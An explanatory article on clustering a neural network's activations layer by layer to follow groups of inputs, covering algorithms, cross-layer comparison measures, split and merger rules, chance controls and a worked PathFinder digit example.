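# Following groups of inputs through a neural network by clustering each layer's activations

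## What layers, activations and clusters are

Layer-wise activation clustering is a way of studying a trained neural network by grouping its inputs at each stage of the computation. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a class label or a prediction of the next word, through a series of steps called layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, for each input. An analyst collects these lists for thousands of inputs, runs a clustering algorithm on each layer's lists separately, and records each input's group at each layer. The sequence of groups for one input is its cluster path.

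The method is used to find which inputs a network treats alike at each depth, and where that changes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering* (Liu and Arık, 2020) gives an example from an image classifier. At an early layer, a cat and a frog fell into the same group because the two pictures had similar outlines and greyish-green colours. By a late layer, the groups mostly followed the class labels and sometimes divided them further, so that one group contained only horses' bodies facing in one direction.

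### Layers and activations

A network is a chain of functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. With three layers, the whole computation is

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

A layer consists of neurons, each of which computes one number in the layer's output. A neuron's weights determine what it computes, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs are mostly right. The clustering described here is done after training, when the weights are fixed.

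For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, or simply the activation (many papers call it the hidden representation). A list of 100 numbers is also a point in a 100-dimensional space, so inputs can be clustered at a layer by the distance between their points. This is usually Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance extended to more dimensions.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it produces one activation vector per layer. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) ran their training examples through a trained network one by one and recorded the activations at all layers. Their digit classifier had 60,000 training images. One of its layers produced 1,568 numbers per image and the next produced 100, so the data for clustering these two layers were two tables of 60,000 rows, one with 1,568 columns and the other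 with 100.

Activations are often processed before they are clustered, and the processing affects which clusters result. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, each neuron slides a small filter over the picture and produces a grid of values, one for each position. Clustering the raw grids would tend to separate an animal at the top of a picture from the same animal at the bottom. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, therefore reduced each grid to a summary and tried several summaries. They compared three at the same early layer of Inception V3, a well-known image classifier. Using the maximum of each grid grouped pictures with an artificial white background together with pictures that merely contained bright areas. Using the mean gave three separate groups of white-background pictures, and using the mean and standard deviation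 together gave one group that held most of them.

A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. The analyst then usually clusters words in context, so the same word in two sentences gives two points.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activations at different depths have an unusually close relation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector, the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds its result. If e is the initial vector for a token (its embedding) and o₁, o₂, o₃ are the outputs of the first three layers, the stream after layer 3 is

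e + o₁ + o₂ + o₃

The stream has the same width at every layer of a given model, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Two tokens that are neighbours after layer 10 may still be neighbours after layer 11 because most of the sum has not changed. Stable groups are therefore less surprising in a transformer than in a network where each layer replaces the previous layer's output.

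Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred axes, since rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give the same model. Rotation does not change Euclidean distances, so clusters based on them do not depend on the axes. Bäuerle and colleagues rescaled each coordinate separately so that neurons with a large range would not dominate, but this makes the clusters depend on the axes.

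### Comparing inputs layer by layer

İrsoy and Alpaydın started from deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that Papernot and McDaniel (2018) proposed in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* for checking a classifier's predictions. For a new input, the method finds the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer (Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75) and collects the examples' labels. Suppose the network labels a picture "panda". If the neighbours are pandas at every layer, the training data support the prediction. If they are pandas at the early layers and school buses at later ones, or the reverse, something has gone wrong in the network's processing.

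Papernot and McDaniel turn this into a score called nonconformity. For an input x and a label j, it is the number of x's neighbours, summed over all layers, whose label is not j. With three layers and 75 neighbours at each, it runs from 0 (every neighbour has label j) to 225 (none does). They define a prediction's credibility as the share of held-out labelled examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as that of the input with its predicted label. On distorted images and on images from classes absent from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. They also claimed some protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, but later researchers have contested that claim.

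The method draws on Papernot and McDaniel's argument that when a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved it away from inputs of its own class and towards inputs of the wrong one. This assumes that the input starts out near its own class, which may not be true in raw pixels, where two photographs of dogs can easily differ more than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same lawn. The argument is still useful because it treats a change of neighbours as something that can be located in the network.

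A list of nearest neighbours describes one input, whereas clustering covers the whole dataset and replaces each input's long activation vector with a single group number. This makes it possible to count how many inputs move from one group to another between layers. However, clustering also draws borders between groups, so two inputs with almost identical activations can receive different labels, which never happens with a list of neighbours.

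### Three ways of forming clusters

K-means is the simplest algorithm in common use. It works as follows:

1. Choose K, the number of clusters, and pick K starting points, for example K of the activations at random. These are the first centroids.
2. Assign every activation to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the activations assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centroids stop moving, or nearly so.

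The goal is to minimize the within-cluster sum of squares, which is the squared distance from each activation to its centroid, added up over all activations. Neither step can increase this sum, so the algorithm converges, but it may not reach the smallest possible sum. Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit tall, and K = 2. The best clustering pairs the two left corners and the two right corners, for a sum of 1. But if the starting centroids are the two left corners, the algorithm pairs the two top corners and the two bottom corners. The centroids then move to the midpoints of the long sides. Each point is already closest to its own centroid, so the clusters stop changing and the sum stays at 16.

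The standard remedy is to run the algorithm several times from different random seeds and keep the best run. İrsoy and Alpaydın ran it ten times. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the manual page for a widely used Python library, also recommends starting with centroids that are far apart. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee the same clusters each time. In *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study*, Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) found that the library's k-means gave inconsistent results when it ran on more than two processor threads. They suspect a fault in the code's parallel processing. Running k-means on a single thread avoids the problem.

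K-means assigns every point to the nearest centroid, so the borders between clusters are flat. It does best with compact, roundish groups of similar spread, and it cuts long or curved groups into pieces. Activations lie in spaces with very many dimensions. According to the scikit-learn page, Euclidean distances become inflated in such spaces, and it suggests compressing the data before clustering.

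Agglomerative clustering works from the bottom up. Each activation begins as a cluster of its own, the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until only one remains, and the analyst cuts the resulting tree at the desired number of groups. Under Ward's criterion, each step merges the pair that adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares. For clusters A and B with centroids a and b, Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the cost of a merger as

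(|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

where |A| is the number of members of A and the last term is the squared distance between the centroids. Ward's method shares the preference of k-means for compact groups. It needs no random start, but it never undoes a merger. The size term also makes large clusters expensive to join, and *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) contains a neat example of the damage. Three groups sit on a line, A with 4n points and B and C with n each. Merging A with B costs 20n and merging B with C costs 18n, so Ward's method joins B to C. Working back from the formula, B is 5 units from A and 6 from C: the method has picked the more distant partner because it is smaller. Software is a further trap. Murtagh and Legendre found that programs offering "Ward" expected different inputs, some plain distances and some squared ones, and that the wrong kind could produce a very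 different tree.

Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by emptier space. DBSCAN, the classic version, takes a radius and a minimum number of points. A point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and any other point within the radius of a core point joins that point's cluster. The remaining points are noise and belong to no cluster. Clusters can have any shape, and the analyst does not choose how many there are. Using one radius for all clusters assumes that they are about equally dense. HDBSCAN relaxes this assumption by considering all radii. Bäuerle and colleagues used it on image networks, where some images are noise at the early layers and join a cluster only late in the network, so their paths have gaps. Other studies locate the peaks of the density and build clusters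 around them.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Minimizing the within-cluster sum of squares does not give a useful K, because the lowest possible sum never rises as K increases and reaches zero when every input has its own cluster. The usual rules of thumb are to find the point where extra clusters stop helping much (the "elbow") or to measure how much closer each input lies to its own cluster than to the next nearest one (the silhouette). Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, tried both on a language model and found neither reliable. They chose 1,000 clusters by experiment, to avoid having many clusters of over 1,000 tokens or many tiny ones with fewer than five distinct words.

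| Study | Network | Algorithm | Clusters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| İrsoy and Alpaydın | Digit classifier | K-means | 30, then 15 |
| İrsoy and Alpaydın | Face classifier | K-means | 100, then 20 |
| Liu and Arık | Classifier of small photographs | K centroids in a compressed space | 15 at each of four layers |
| Dalvi and colleagues | BERT, a language model | Ward | 1,000 |
| Bäuerle and colleagues | Several image classifiers | HDBSCAN | Not set; at least five inputs in each |

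İrsoy and Alpaydın explain that too small a K puts different activations in the same cluster, while too large a K splits natural groups into fragments. They prefer to err towards a larger K, which seems right for exploration because an analyst can join two fragments by eye but cannot see a division that the algorithm never made.

Any choice of the number of clusters affects how inputs appear to move between layers. If one layer has 30 clusters and the next has 15, some of the 30 must flow into the same cluster whatever the network does, so part of the merging comes from the analyst's choice. Using the same number at every layer removes that forced merging, but it assumes that every layer holds equally many groups. Where a layer holds fewer, the algorithm will split a group to make up the number. Algorithms that find the number themselves still depend on other choices by the analyst. Bäuerle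 and colleagues had to choose a minimum cluster size and whether to take coarse or fine branches of the cluster tree (they took the fine ones), and at most layers, feeding in more images produced more groups.

### Inputs, neurons and concepts

In the table of activations for one layer, each row is an input and each column is a neuron. The studies here cluster the rows. Clustering the columns instead groups neurons that respond to similar things, and can reveal, for example, that some of them are redundant. Bäuerle and colleagues contrast their own method with NeuroCartography, a tool that clusters neurons. The two kinds of clustering are easy to confuse, partly because the wording in papers is loose. Dalvi and colleagues write at one point that they cluster "the hidden nodes", although they group words.

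Many of these papers call their groups concepts. Here, a concept is any group of inputs that a layer places close together, whether or not a person can say what they have in common. But Dalvi and colleagues count a cluster as a concept only if a human annotator finds a linguistic relation among its words, and otherwise call it "uninterpretable". *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering procedure but counts every cluster as a latent concept.

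Bäuerle and colleagues showed groups of images to eight machine-learning practitioners, who mostly gave them similar titles, such as "winged animals", but the researchers warn that a label people agree on may not describe what the network responds to. For example, one group from a late layer of an image classifier consisted of pictures of people holding fish. Some of the output-layer groups for kinds of fish also contained only people holding fish, and nearly all the training pictures of one species, the tench, turned out to be of this sort. Anyone who named such an output group "tench" would have matched the class label but missed the possibility that the network had learned to recognize the angler as well as the fish.

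A cluster that people cannot name is just as hard to interpret. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found a meaning in 243 of the 279 clusters they examined and none in the other 36. The paper suggests that such clusters may reflect relations between words that the model uses but people do not notice. They may equally be by-products of setting the number of clusters to exactly 1,000.

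## How clusters at different layers are labelled and compared

Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily. Two runs of k-means can find the same groups but number them differently, and the numbers at one layer have no connection to those at the next. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) clustered the activations at four layers of a network that tells cats from dogs. One group of 4,578 images, all but 52 of them dogs, had the path 0→1→1→1. Almost exactly the same images formed cluster 0 at the first of the four layers and cluster 1 at the other three, so the change from 0 to 1 reflects the numbering rather than a change in how the images were grouped.

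The simplest remedy is to label each cluster with both its layer and its cluster number. The dogs' path then becomes L1_C0→L2_C1→L3_C1→L4_C1, counting the analysed layers from 1, and readers won't mistake L2_C1 for a continuation of L1_C1. However, a group's label now changes at every layer, even if the group stays intact. To find out which clusters correspond, the analyst has to compare their members, which is possible because the same inputs pass through every layer.

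### The transition table

Suppose an analyst clusters the activations for twelve words at three layers of a language model, with two clusters at each layer.

| Cluster | Members |
|---|---|
| L1_C0 | cat, dog, horse, run, jump, swim |
| L1_C1 | table, chair, lamp, red, cold, soft |
| L2_C0 | cat, dog, horse, table, chair, lamp |
| L2_C1 | run, jump, swim, red, cold, soft |
| L3_C0 | cat, dog, horse, table, chair |
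| L3_C1 | run, jump, swim, red, cold, soft, lamp |

At layer 1, words for animals share a cluster with words for ways of moving, and words for household objects share one with words for qualities. At layer 2, the six nouns are in the same cluster. At layer 3, the only change is that "lamp" is no longer in the cluster with the other five nouns.

The transition table counts the inputs that lie in cluster a at one layer and in cluster b at a later one. İrsoy and Alpaydın build their analysis on these counts, which they draw as a flow chart called a Sankey diagram. For the twelve words the counts are:

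| From | To C0 of the next layer | To C1 of the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| L1_C0 | 3 | 3 |
| L1_C1 | 3 | 3 |
| L2_C0 | 5 | 1 |
| L2_C1 | 0 | 6 |

Renumbering the clusters reorders the table's rows or columns but changes no counts, so measures computed from the whole table do not depend on the numbering.

Tables for neighbouring layers leave out some of what the full paths contain. The counts above do not reveal whether the word that left the nouns at layer 3 had started in L1_C0 or in L1_C1. The paths do:

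- L1_C0→L2_C0→L3_C0: cat, dog, horse
- L1_C0→L2_C1→L3_C1: run, jump, swim
- L1_C1→L2_C0→L3_C0: table, chair
- L1_C1→L2_C0→L3_C1: lamp
- L1_C1→L2_C1→L3_C1: red, cold, soft

The number of possible paths is the product of the cluster counts, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, of which five occur. Kroeger and Bindschaedler use this product to measure how complex an explanation is. Their cat and dog network had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths, and three of those paths held 9,997 images in total. But twelve layers with 1,000 clusters each would allow 10³⁶ paths, and few inputs would probably share a whole path. With that many clusters, comparing two layers at a time is more practical.

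### Overlap between two clusters

The usual measure of membership overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared members divided by the number of inputs that belong to either cluster:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 (no shared members) to 1 (identical clusters). Between layers 1 and 2 of the example, every pair of clusters shares three of the nine words they contain in total, so all four values are 0.33. Between layers 2 and 3, the two noun clusters score 5/6 = 0.83 and the two clusters of other words score 6/7 = 0.86. The noun cluster at layer 2 and L3_C1 share only "lamp", so they score 1/12 = 0.08.

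A Jaccard index of 0.33 is the chance level for two clusters that each hold half the inputs. Two halves drawn at random from twelve words, for example, share three words on average, which gives 0.33. The chance level is lower for smaller clusters. If each cluster holds a tenth of the inputs, two unrelated clusters share about a hundredth of them, and the index is about 0.05. A value of 0.33 would then indicate a strong relation.

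The index also falls when two clusters differ in size. A cluster of ten inputs that passes whole into a cluster of 100 scores only 0.1. Directed overlap handles this case by dividing by the size of one cluster alone:

OL(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For the ten inputs, the forward overlap is 1 because all of them end up in the larger cluster, and the backward overlap is 0.1 because they make up a tenth of it. *Cross-Community Dynamics in Science* (2010) follows groups of researchers over time. It matches each group to the later one with the highest Jaccard index and uses the directed versions of the index to find a group's important ancestors and descendants.

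Another option is to score each member instead of each cluster. *Dynamical Clustering of Exchange Rates* (2009) does this for groups of exchange rates that move together, to avoid ambiguity about which group continues which. For each member, the analyst compares the group that contains it now with the group that contains it later. Using the Jaccard index, "lamp" scores 0.08 between layers 2 and 3, the other five nouns each score 0.83, and the remaining six words each score 0.86. The low score identifies "lamp" as the one word that moved, without anyone having to decide which clusters correspond. Between layers 1 and 2, all twelve words score 0.33.

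### Carrying names forward by matching

Unique labels are awkward to read across many layers, so an analyst may prefer to renumber the clusters to let a group keep its name for as long as it lasts. To do this, the analyst pairs the clusters of one layer with those of the next, usually choosing the one-to-one pairing with the most shared inputs in total. Between layers 2 and 3 of the example, pairing clusters with the same number gives 5 + 6 = 11 shared words, and the crossed pairing gives 1 + 0 = 1, so L3_C0 is given the name of L2_C0.

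With two clusters in each layer there are only two possible pairings, but with 30 there are about 10³². The Hungarian algorithm finds the one with the largest total overlap without trying them all. Matching the clusters with the largest overlap first can miss it. Suppose cluster A shares 10 inputs with X and 9 with Y, while B shares 9 with X and 1 with Y. This method pairs A with X and leaves B with Y, for a total of 11 shared inputs. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 18.

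Optimal matching returns a pairing even when no clusters correspond. Between layers 1 and 2, the two possible pairings tie because each keeps six words in place. In one, the animals and adjectives appear to stay while the verbs and household objects move, and in the other the reverse appears to happen. Both accounts are wrong because both old groups have broken up. An analyst can prevent this by setting a minimum overlap for a match and giving a new name to any cluster that falls below it. Unequal cluster counts cause a similar problem, since some old names must be dropped if the next layer has fewer clusters.

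One-to-one matching cannot represent splits or mergers either. *TextLuas* (2015), a system that follows topics in collections of documents over time, therefore lets a cluster match several others. If two existing clusters match the same new one, the system records a merger. If one cluster matches two new ones, it records a split and starts a new history for the second. The same difficulty arises when researchers match features between the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

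Good matches between neighbouring layers can be misleading over many layers. Suppose a group of ten inputs exchanges one member for an outsider at each layer. Its versions at neighbouring layers share nine of the eleven inputs they contain between them, a Jaccard index of 0.82, so the matching gives the group the same name each time. After ten layers, the group may contain none of its original members. Comparing distant layers directly as well would reveal this change. *Dynamical Clustering of Exchange Rates* describes earlier work that did something similar by linking groups at all times within a set number of steps of each other.

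### Scores for a whole pair of layers

To see where the grouping changes most in a 40-layer network, an analyst needs one number for each pair of layers. The Rand index provides this number by measuring the share of all input pairs on which the two layers' clusterings agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two inputs in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters.

The twelve words make 66 pairs. Layers 1 and 2 put the same 12 pairs together and the same 18 pairs apart, so the index is 30/66 = 0.45. For layers 2 and 3 it is (25 + 30)/66 = 0.83.

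The Rand index has a serious flaw when there are many clusters. Most pairs are then apart in any clustering, so even unrelated clusterings agree about them. With 100 equal clusters at each layer, two random clusterings of a large dataset agree on about 98% of pairs (0.99² + 0.01²). The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Write pairs(n) for n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs among n inputs, and define:

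- S = the sum of pairs(n) over all cells of the transition table, which is the number of pairs together at both layers
- P = the same sum over the cluster sizes at the earlier layer
- Q = the same sum over the cluster sizes at the later layer
- E = P × Q / pairs(N), the value of S expected by chance, where N is the number of inputs

ARI = (S − E) / ((P + Q)/2 − E)

Identical clusterings score 1, and random clusterings with the same cluster sizes score 0 on average. For layers 1 and 2, S is 12, P and Q are both 30, and E is 900/66 = 13.6, so

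ARI = (12 − 13.6) / (30 − 13.6) = −0.10

For layers 2 and 3, S is 25, P is 30, Q is 31 and E is 14.1, which gives (25 − 14.1)/(30.5 − 14.1) = 0.66. The value for the first step is negative because dividing both groups evenly produces slightly fewer shared pairs than the average random division. It does not mean that the second clustering is the opposite of the first. −0.10 is the lowest possible score when both clusterings split the twelve words in half.

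The number of pairs grows with the square of the cluster size, so large clusters dominate the index. A cluster of 1,000 inputs contains 499,500 pairs, while a cluster of 100 contains 4,950. A small cluster can therefore break up completely with little effect on the index.

Mutual information comes from a different idea, namely how much an input's cluster at one layer reveals about its cluster at another. If p(a, b) is the share of inputs in cell (a, b) of the transition table, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares in each cluster, then

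I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂[ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

The result is in bits, and empty cells count as zero. It is 0 between layers 1 and 2, because the words in each layer 1 cluster are split evenly between the two layer 2 clusters. It is 0.65 bits between layers 2 and 3, out of the 0.98 bits needed to specify a word's cluster at layer 3.

Mutual information also needs a correction for chance. Two random splits of the twelve words into equal halves have 0.07 bits of mutual information on average, and this chance level is higher when there are many clusters and few inputs. If every input has its own cluster at one layer, those clusters determine the clusters at every other layer, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the chance level in the same way as the adjusted Rand index.

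A single number cannot show which groups two layers have in common, a limitation of all these scores that *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) emphasises. The paper compares layers within and between vision transformers, which process images in patches. Its measure is a generalised Rand index that also accepts partial membership, so an activation can belong 70% to one cluster and 20% to another. The measure is then broken down into a distance for each pair of clusters. When membership is all or nothing, this distance is the share of input pairs that exactly one of the two clusters separates, with one input inside the cluster and one outside.

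The breakdown can mislead when there are few clusters. In the example, the distance between the noun clusters L2_C0 and L3_C0 is 11/66 = 0.17, but so is the distance between L2_C0 and L3_C1, which share only "lamp". This happens because, when a layer has two clusters, each contains exactly the inputs the other leaves out, so both separate the same pairs. The transition table does not have this problem and is worth printing beside any summary score.

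### Rules for splits and mergers

To count splits and mergers, an analyst needs rules for recognising them in the transition table. A widely used set comes from MONIC, a framework that Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi, Theodoridis and Schult introduced in 2006 to follow clusters, such as types of customer or topics in scientific papers, as new data arrived.

Spiliopoulou, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2013), in *MONIC and Followups on Modeling and Monitoring Cluster Transitions*, explain that MONIC defines a cluster by its members rather than its position. It therefore still works when the features describing the data change, as when new words appear in a stream of documents. This makes it suitable for neural networks, where each layer has its own neurons. MONIC also distinguishes between external and internal transitions. External transitions are changes in a cluster's relation to other clusters (survival,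 splitting, absorption, disappearance and appearance). Internal transitions are changes in a surviving cluster's size, compactness or location.

Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Cluster Analysis to Detect and Track Novelty in Network Telescopes*, give an adapted version in explicit formulas. They used it to follow groups of computers that send unsolicited internet traffic, many of which fall silent from one day to the next. Since every input is present at every layer of a neural network, the corrections for missing members drop out. With their thresholds of 65% for a strong match and 30% for a loose one, the rules for an earlier cluster A and a later cluster B become:

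- **Survived:** B receives at least 65% of A. If another earlier cluster also sends at least 65% of its members to B, then A must make up at least 65% of B.
- **Absorbed:** B receives at least 65% of A and at least 65% of some other cluster, and A makes up less than 65% of B.
- **Split:** no later cluster receives 65% of A, but at least one receives 30%.
- **Disappeared:** no later cluster receives 30% of A, or at least 65% of A becomes noise, if the clustering is density-based.
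- **Emerged:** no earlier cluster sends 65% of its members to B, or several do and none of them makes up 65% of B.

In the twelve-word example, both clusters at layer 1 split, and both clusters at layer 2 are new. The layer 2 clusters survive to layer 3, and "lamp" leaving its cluster does not count as an event.

*Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) uses a looser rule, under which a single shared member is enough for a merger or a split once groups have been linked into one history. Applied directly to the words, this rule would make L2_C0 a split and L3_C1 a merger because of "lamp" alone. In a dataset of thousands of inputs, a few stray inputs would make nearly every cluster count as both a split and a merger.

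Thresholds solve this problem but can produce odd labels. If a cluster divides evenly into four, 25% of its members go to each successor. None reaches 30%, so the rules class the cluster as having disappeared. If 40% of a cluster's members go to one successor and 10% to each of six others, the cluster counts as split, although "mostly dissolved" would be a better description. A stricter rule for splits could require at least two successors above the lower threshold.

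Going by the three main paths in the cat and dog network, the 5,419 images in one cluster at the third analysed layer divide between two clusters at the last layer, with 4,572 in one and 847 in the other. The rules class the first as a survivor, since it received 84% of the members, and the second as newly emerged. But all 847 images came from the same parent, as the backward overlap of 1 shows, so most people would call this a split.

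*clusTransition* (Atif, 2021), a software package that implements MONIC, sets the default thresholds at 70% and 30%. Huang and colleagues report that the choice of thresholds had little effect on their results. This may be partly because 85% of the clusters of known senders in their data survived from one day to the next. Results for a network would be far more sensitive to the upper threshold if between half and three quarters of a cluster's members often went to one successor, so it makes sense to repeat the count at several settings.

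Groups can also vanish and later return. *Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (2017), a survey of methods for following groups in changing networks, calls this resurgence and lists it with seven other events: birth, death, growth, contraction, merger, split and continuation. If a cluster is present at layers 4 and 6 but missing at layer 5, comparisons of neighbouring layers will record a death and a birth. The network may have separated the inputs and reunited them, or the clustering at layer 5 may have failed to find the group. To avoid recording false deaths, *TextLuas* ends a cluster's history only after it has been missing for a set number of consecutive steps.

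### Centroid similarity

Membership overlap measures which inputs are in a group but not the group's location, which the centroid gives. To test whether a surviving cluster has moved, Atif's package divides the distance between the cluster's old and new centroids by the smaller of the two cluster radii. This requires both centroids to lie in the same space.

Centroids from different layers usually can't be compared directly, because each layer has its own activation space. In İrsoy and Alpaydın's digit classifier, the two clustered layers differ in width, so there is no direct distance or angle between their centroids. Even when two layers of an ordinary network have the same width, the fifth number at one layer and the fifth number at the next come from unrelated neurons. The residual stream of a transformer is an exception, because all the layers share it.

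Where centroids are comparable, analysts usually use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the centroids point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. A component common to all activations can hide differences between centroids. Suppose a cluster's centroid is (10, 1, 0) at one layer and (10, 0, 1) at a later one. The cosine is 100/101 = 0.99, so the cluster seems almost unchanged. But if every activation at both layers contains the same (10, 0, 0), that component doesn't help tell inputs apart. Without it, the centroids are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

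Centring removes the common part by subtracting a layer's average activation over all inputs from each of that layer's centroids. The average must cover all inputs because subtracting the midpoint of the two centroids being compared would turn any distinct pair into exact opposites, such as (0, ½, −½) and (0, −½, ½), with a cosine of −1.

When two layers have different spaces, the analyst can fit a map, usually a linear one, that predicts an input's activation at the later layer from its activation at the earlier one, and then apply the map to the earlier centroids. The analyst has to test the map on inputs that were not used to fit it, because a linear map from a layer of 1,568 numbers can generally reproduce its targets perfectly when there are fewer than 1,568 inputs.

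Even an accurate linear map can mislead, because it may stretch some directions and shrink others, undoing the change the analyst wants to detect. Allowing only rotations and a change of overall scale is stricter, since these preserve the relative distances between inputs. If the map is accurate, a mapped centroid is also close to the average position of the old cluster's members at the new layer. Finding the nearest new centroid is then a way of finding where those members went, which the transition table shows more directly.

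The remaining approach is to compare the distances among centroids within each layer. If the cat cluster is 2 units from the dog cluster and 6 from the truck cluster at one layer, and 1 and 3 units away at the next, the distances have halved but their proportions are the same. The layers can have different widths, but the clusters must be matched correctly between them. An analyst can avoid matching by fixing the groups in advance, for example by class label, and computing each group's centroid at every layer. Centred kernel alignment is a common way of comparing layers that works similarly but without clusters. It compares the similarities among all the inputs at one layer with those at another. As Vielhaben and colleagues point out, it too gives a single number.

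Once centroids are comparable, the combination of centroid similarity and membership overlap is more informative than either alone.

| Centroid similarity | Membership overlap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The group is stable. |
| High | Low | Members have changed places while the centroids stayed put, or a shared component is hiding a change. |
| Low | High | The group has moved as a whole, so the network encodes it differently but still treats its members alike. |
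| Low | Low | The inputs have regrouped, or the clustering is unstable. |

The second row is the easiest to misread. If half of one cluster swaps places with half of an equally large one, both centroids can stay in place while the Jaccard index drops to 0.33, so an analyst who tracked only the centroids would report no change. The third row matters because low centroid similarity alone is not evidence of reorganisation, which is a change in which inputs are grouped together.

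Centroids are also poor summaries of some shapes. If a group's activations form a ring, the centroid lies in the empty middle, and an activation from a different group could be nearer to it than any member is. Vielhaben and colleagues avoid centroids for this reason. They argue that assuming a round cluster distorts measurements of how close inputs are to a group, and therefore distorts the comparison between layers.

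### Controls for chance and for the choice of clusters

An adjusted Rand index of 0.68 between two layers could reflect a real change or an unstable algorithm. The most direct check is to cluster a single layer twice with different random seeds and compare the two results with the same measure. A score of 0.68 between the layers is evidence of reorganisation if reseeding either layer gives 0.95, but not if it gives about 0.70. Vielhaben and colleagues ran this kind of check, comparing two runs with different initialisations at each layer.

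K-means users routinely restart the algorithm, but the restarts show how much the clusters vary only if users compare the results. İrsoy and Alpaydın kept the best of ten runs, which improves the fit, but they did not compare the ten results with each other.

Ward's method has no random start, so changing the seed has no effect. The analyst can instead draw two random samples, each with 80% of the inputs, cluster each sample separately, and compare the labels of the inputs in both (about 64% of the total). Resampling is also useful for k-means, because clusters that stay the same under a new seed may still depend on which inputs were in the dataset. Both tests differ from path agreement, a measure from Kroeger and Bindschaedler that compares an input's path with that of a slightly altered copy.

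If the two layers have different numbers of clusters, the control must have the same difference. For example, if one layer has 30 clusters and the next has 15, the analyst can cluster a single layer into 30 and then into 15 to measure how much merging results from the change in cluster count alone.

Shuffling tests for the opposite error, in which unrelated clusterings appear to correspond. The analyst keeps the cluster sizes at one layer and repeatedly reassigns the inputs to clusters at random, recomputing the overlap each time. For layers 2 and 3 of the twelve-word example, only 12 of the 792 possible assignments (1.5%) give an adjusted Rand index as high as 0.66. For layers 1 and 2, the real assignment gives the lowest possible score.

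Shuffling also corrects for the overlap that matching adds by choosing the best pairing. For two unrelated splits of the twelve words into halves, the best pairing has an average Jaccard index of 0.45, compared with 0.33 when each half of one split is divided evenly between the halves of the other. An analyst who reports overlaps after matching should therefore match the shuffled clusters too.

With thousands of inputs, though, the clusters at almost any two layers of a trained network will overlap more than they would after a random shuffle, since both layers process the same inputs and usually preserve something about them. A stricter test is to shuffle only among inputs with the same class label. If the real overlap is still higher, the layers have more in common than the classes alone would explain.

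The last control is to repeat the comparison with different numbers of clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tried a range of K at each layer, but only to select one value. The twelve words show why a single value can mislead. Suppose they form four tight groups of three at the corners of a rectangle, with animals at the bottom left, verbs at the top left, household objects at the bottom right and adjectives at the top right. At layer 1 the rectangle is 1.1 units wide and 1 unit tall, so the best division into two clusters separates left from right, which produces L1_C0 and L1_C1. At layer 2 the rectangle is 1 unit wide and 1.1 units tall, so the best division separates bottom from top, which puts the nouns in one cluster and the verbs and adjectives in the other.

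With K = 2, the adjusted Rand index between these two layers is −0.10, the lowest possible score. With K = 4, the clusters are the same four groups at both layers and the index is 1. The network has changed the proportions of the rectangle by about a tenth, which appears as a complete reorganisation with K = 2 and as no change with K = 4.

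## Decision paths in digit and face classifiers

İrsoy and Alpaydın's *PathFinder* is an early description of the whole method. Its main claim is that inputs of the same class follow only a few of the many possible paths through a network. İrsoy and Alpaydın call these common paths decision paths. They looked for them in a handwritten digit classifier, a face classifier and a recurrent network that processes pen movements. Kroeger and Bindschaedler, who later added measures of fidelity and stability, credit *PathFinder* with first showing that clustered activations give informative paths through a network.

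### Writing styles in handwritten digits

The digit classifier learned from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and labelled 99.25% of the test images correctly. İrsoy and Alpaydın clustered the training images at two of its layers with k-means and counted the flows between the clusters. With 30 clusters at one layer and 15 at the next, there are 450 possible paths. Over 97% of the zeros followed just four of them:

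- L1_C17→L2_C7
- L1_C15→L2_C7
- L1_C8→L2_C7
- L1_C23→L2_C7

İrsoy and Alpaydın interpret the four earlier clusters as four ways of writing a zero. A slanted zero and a round one differ in their pixels, so it makes sense that an early layer would keep them apart. By the next layer, nearly all the zeros are clustered together.

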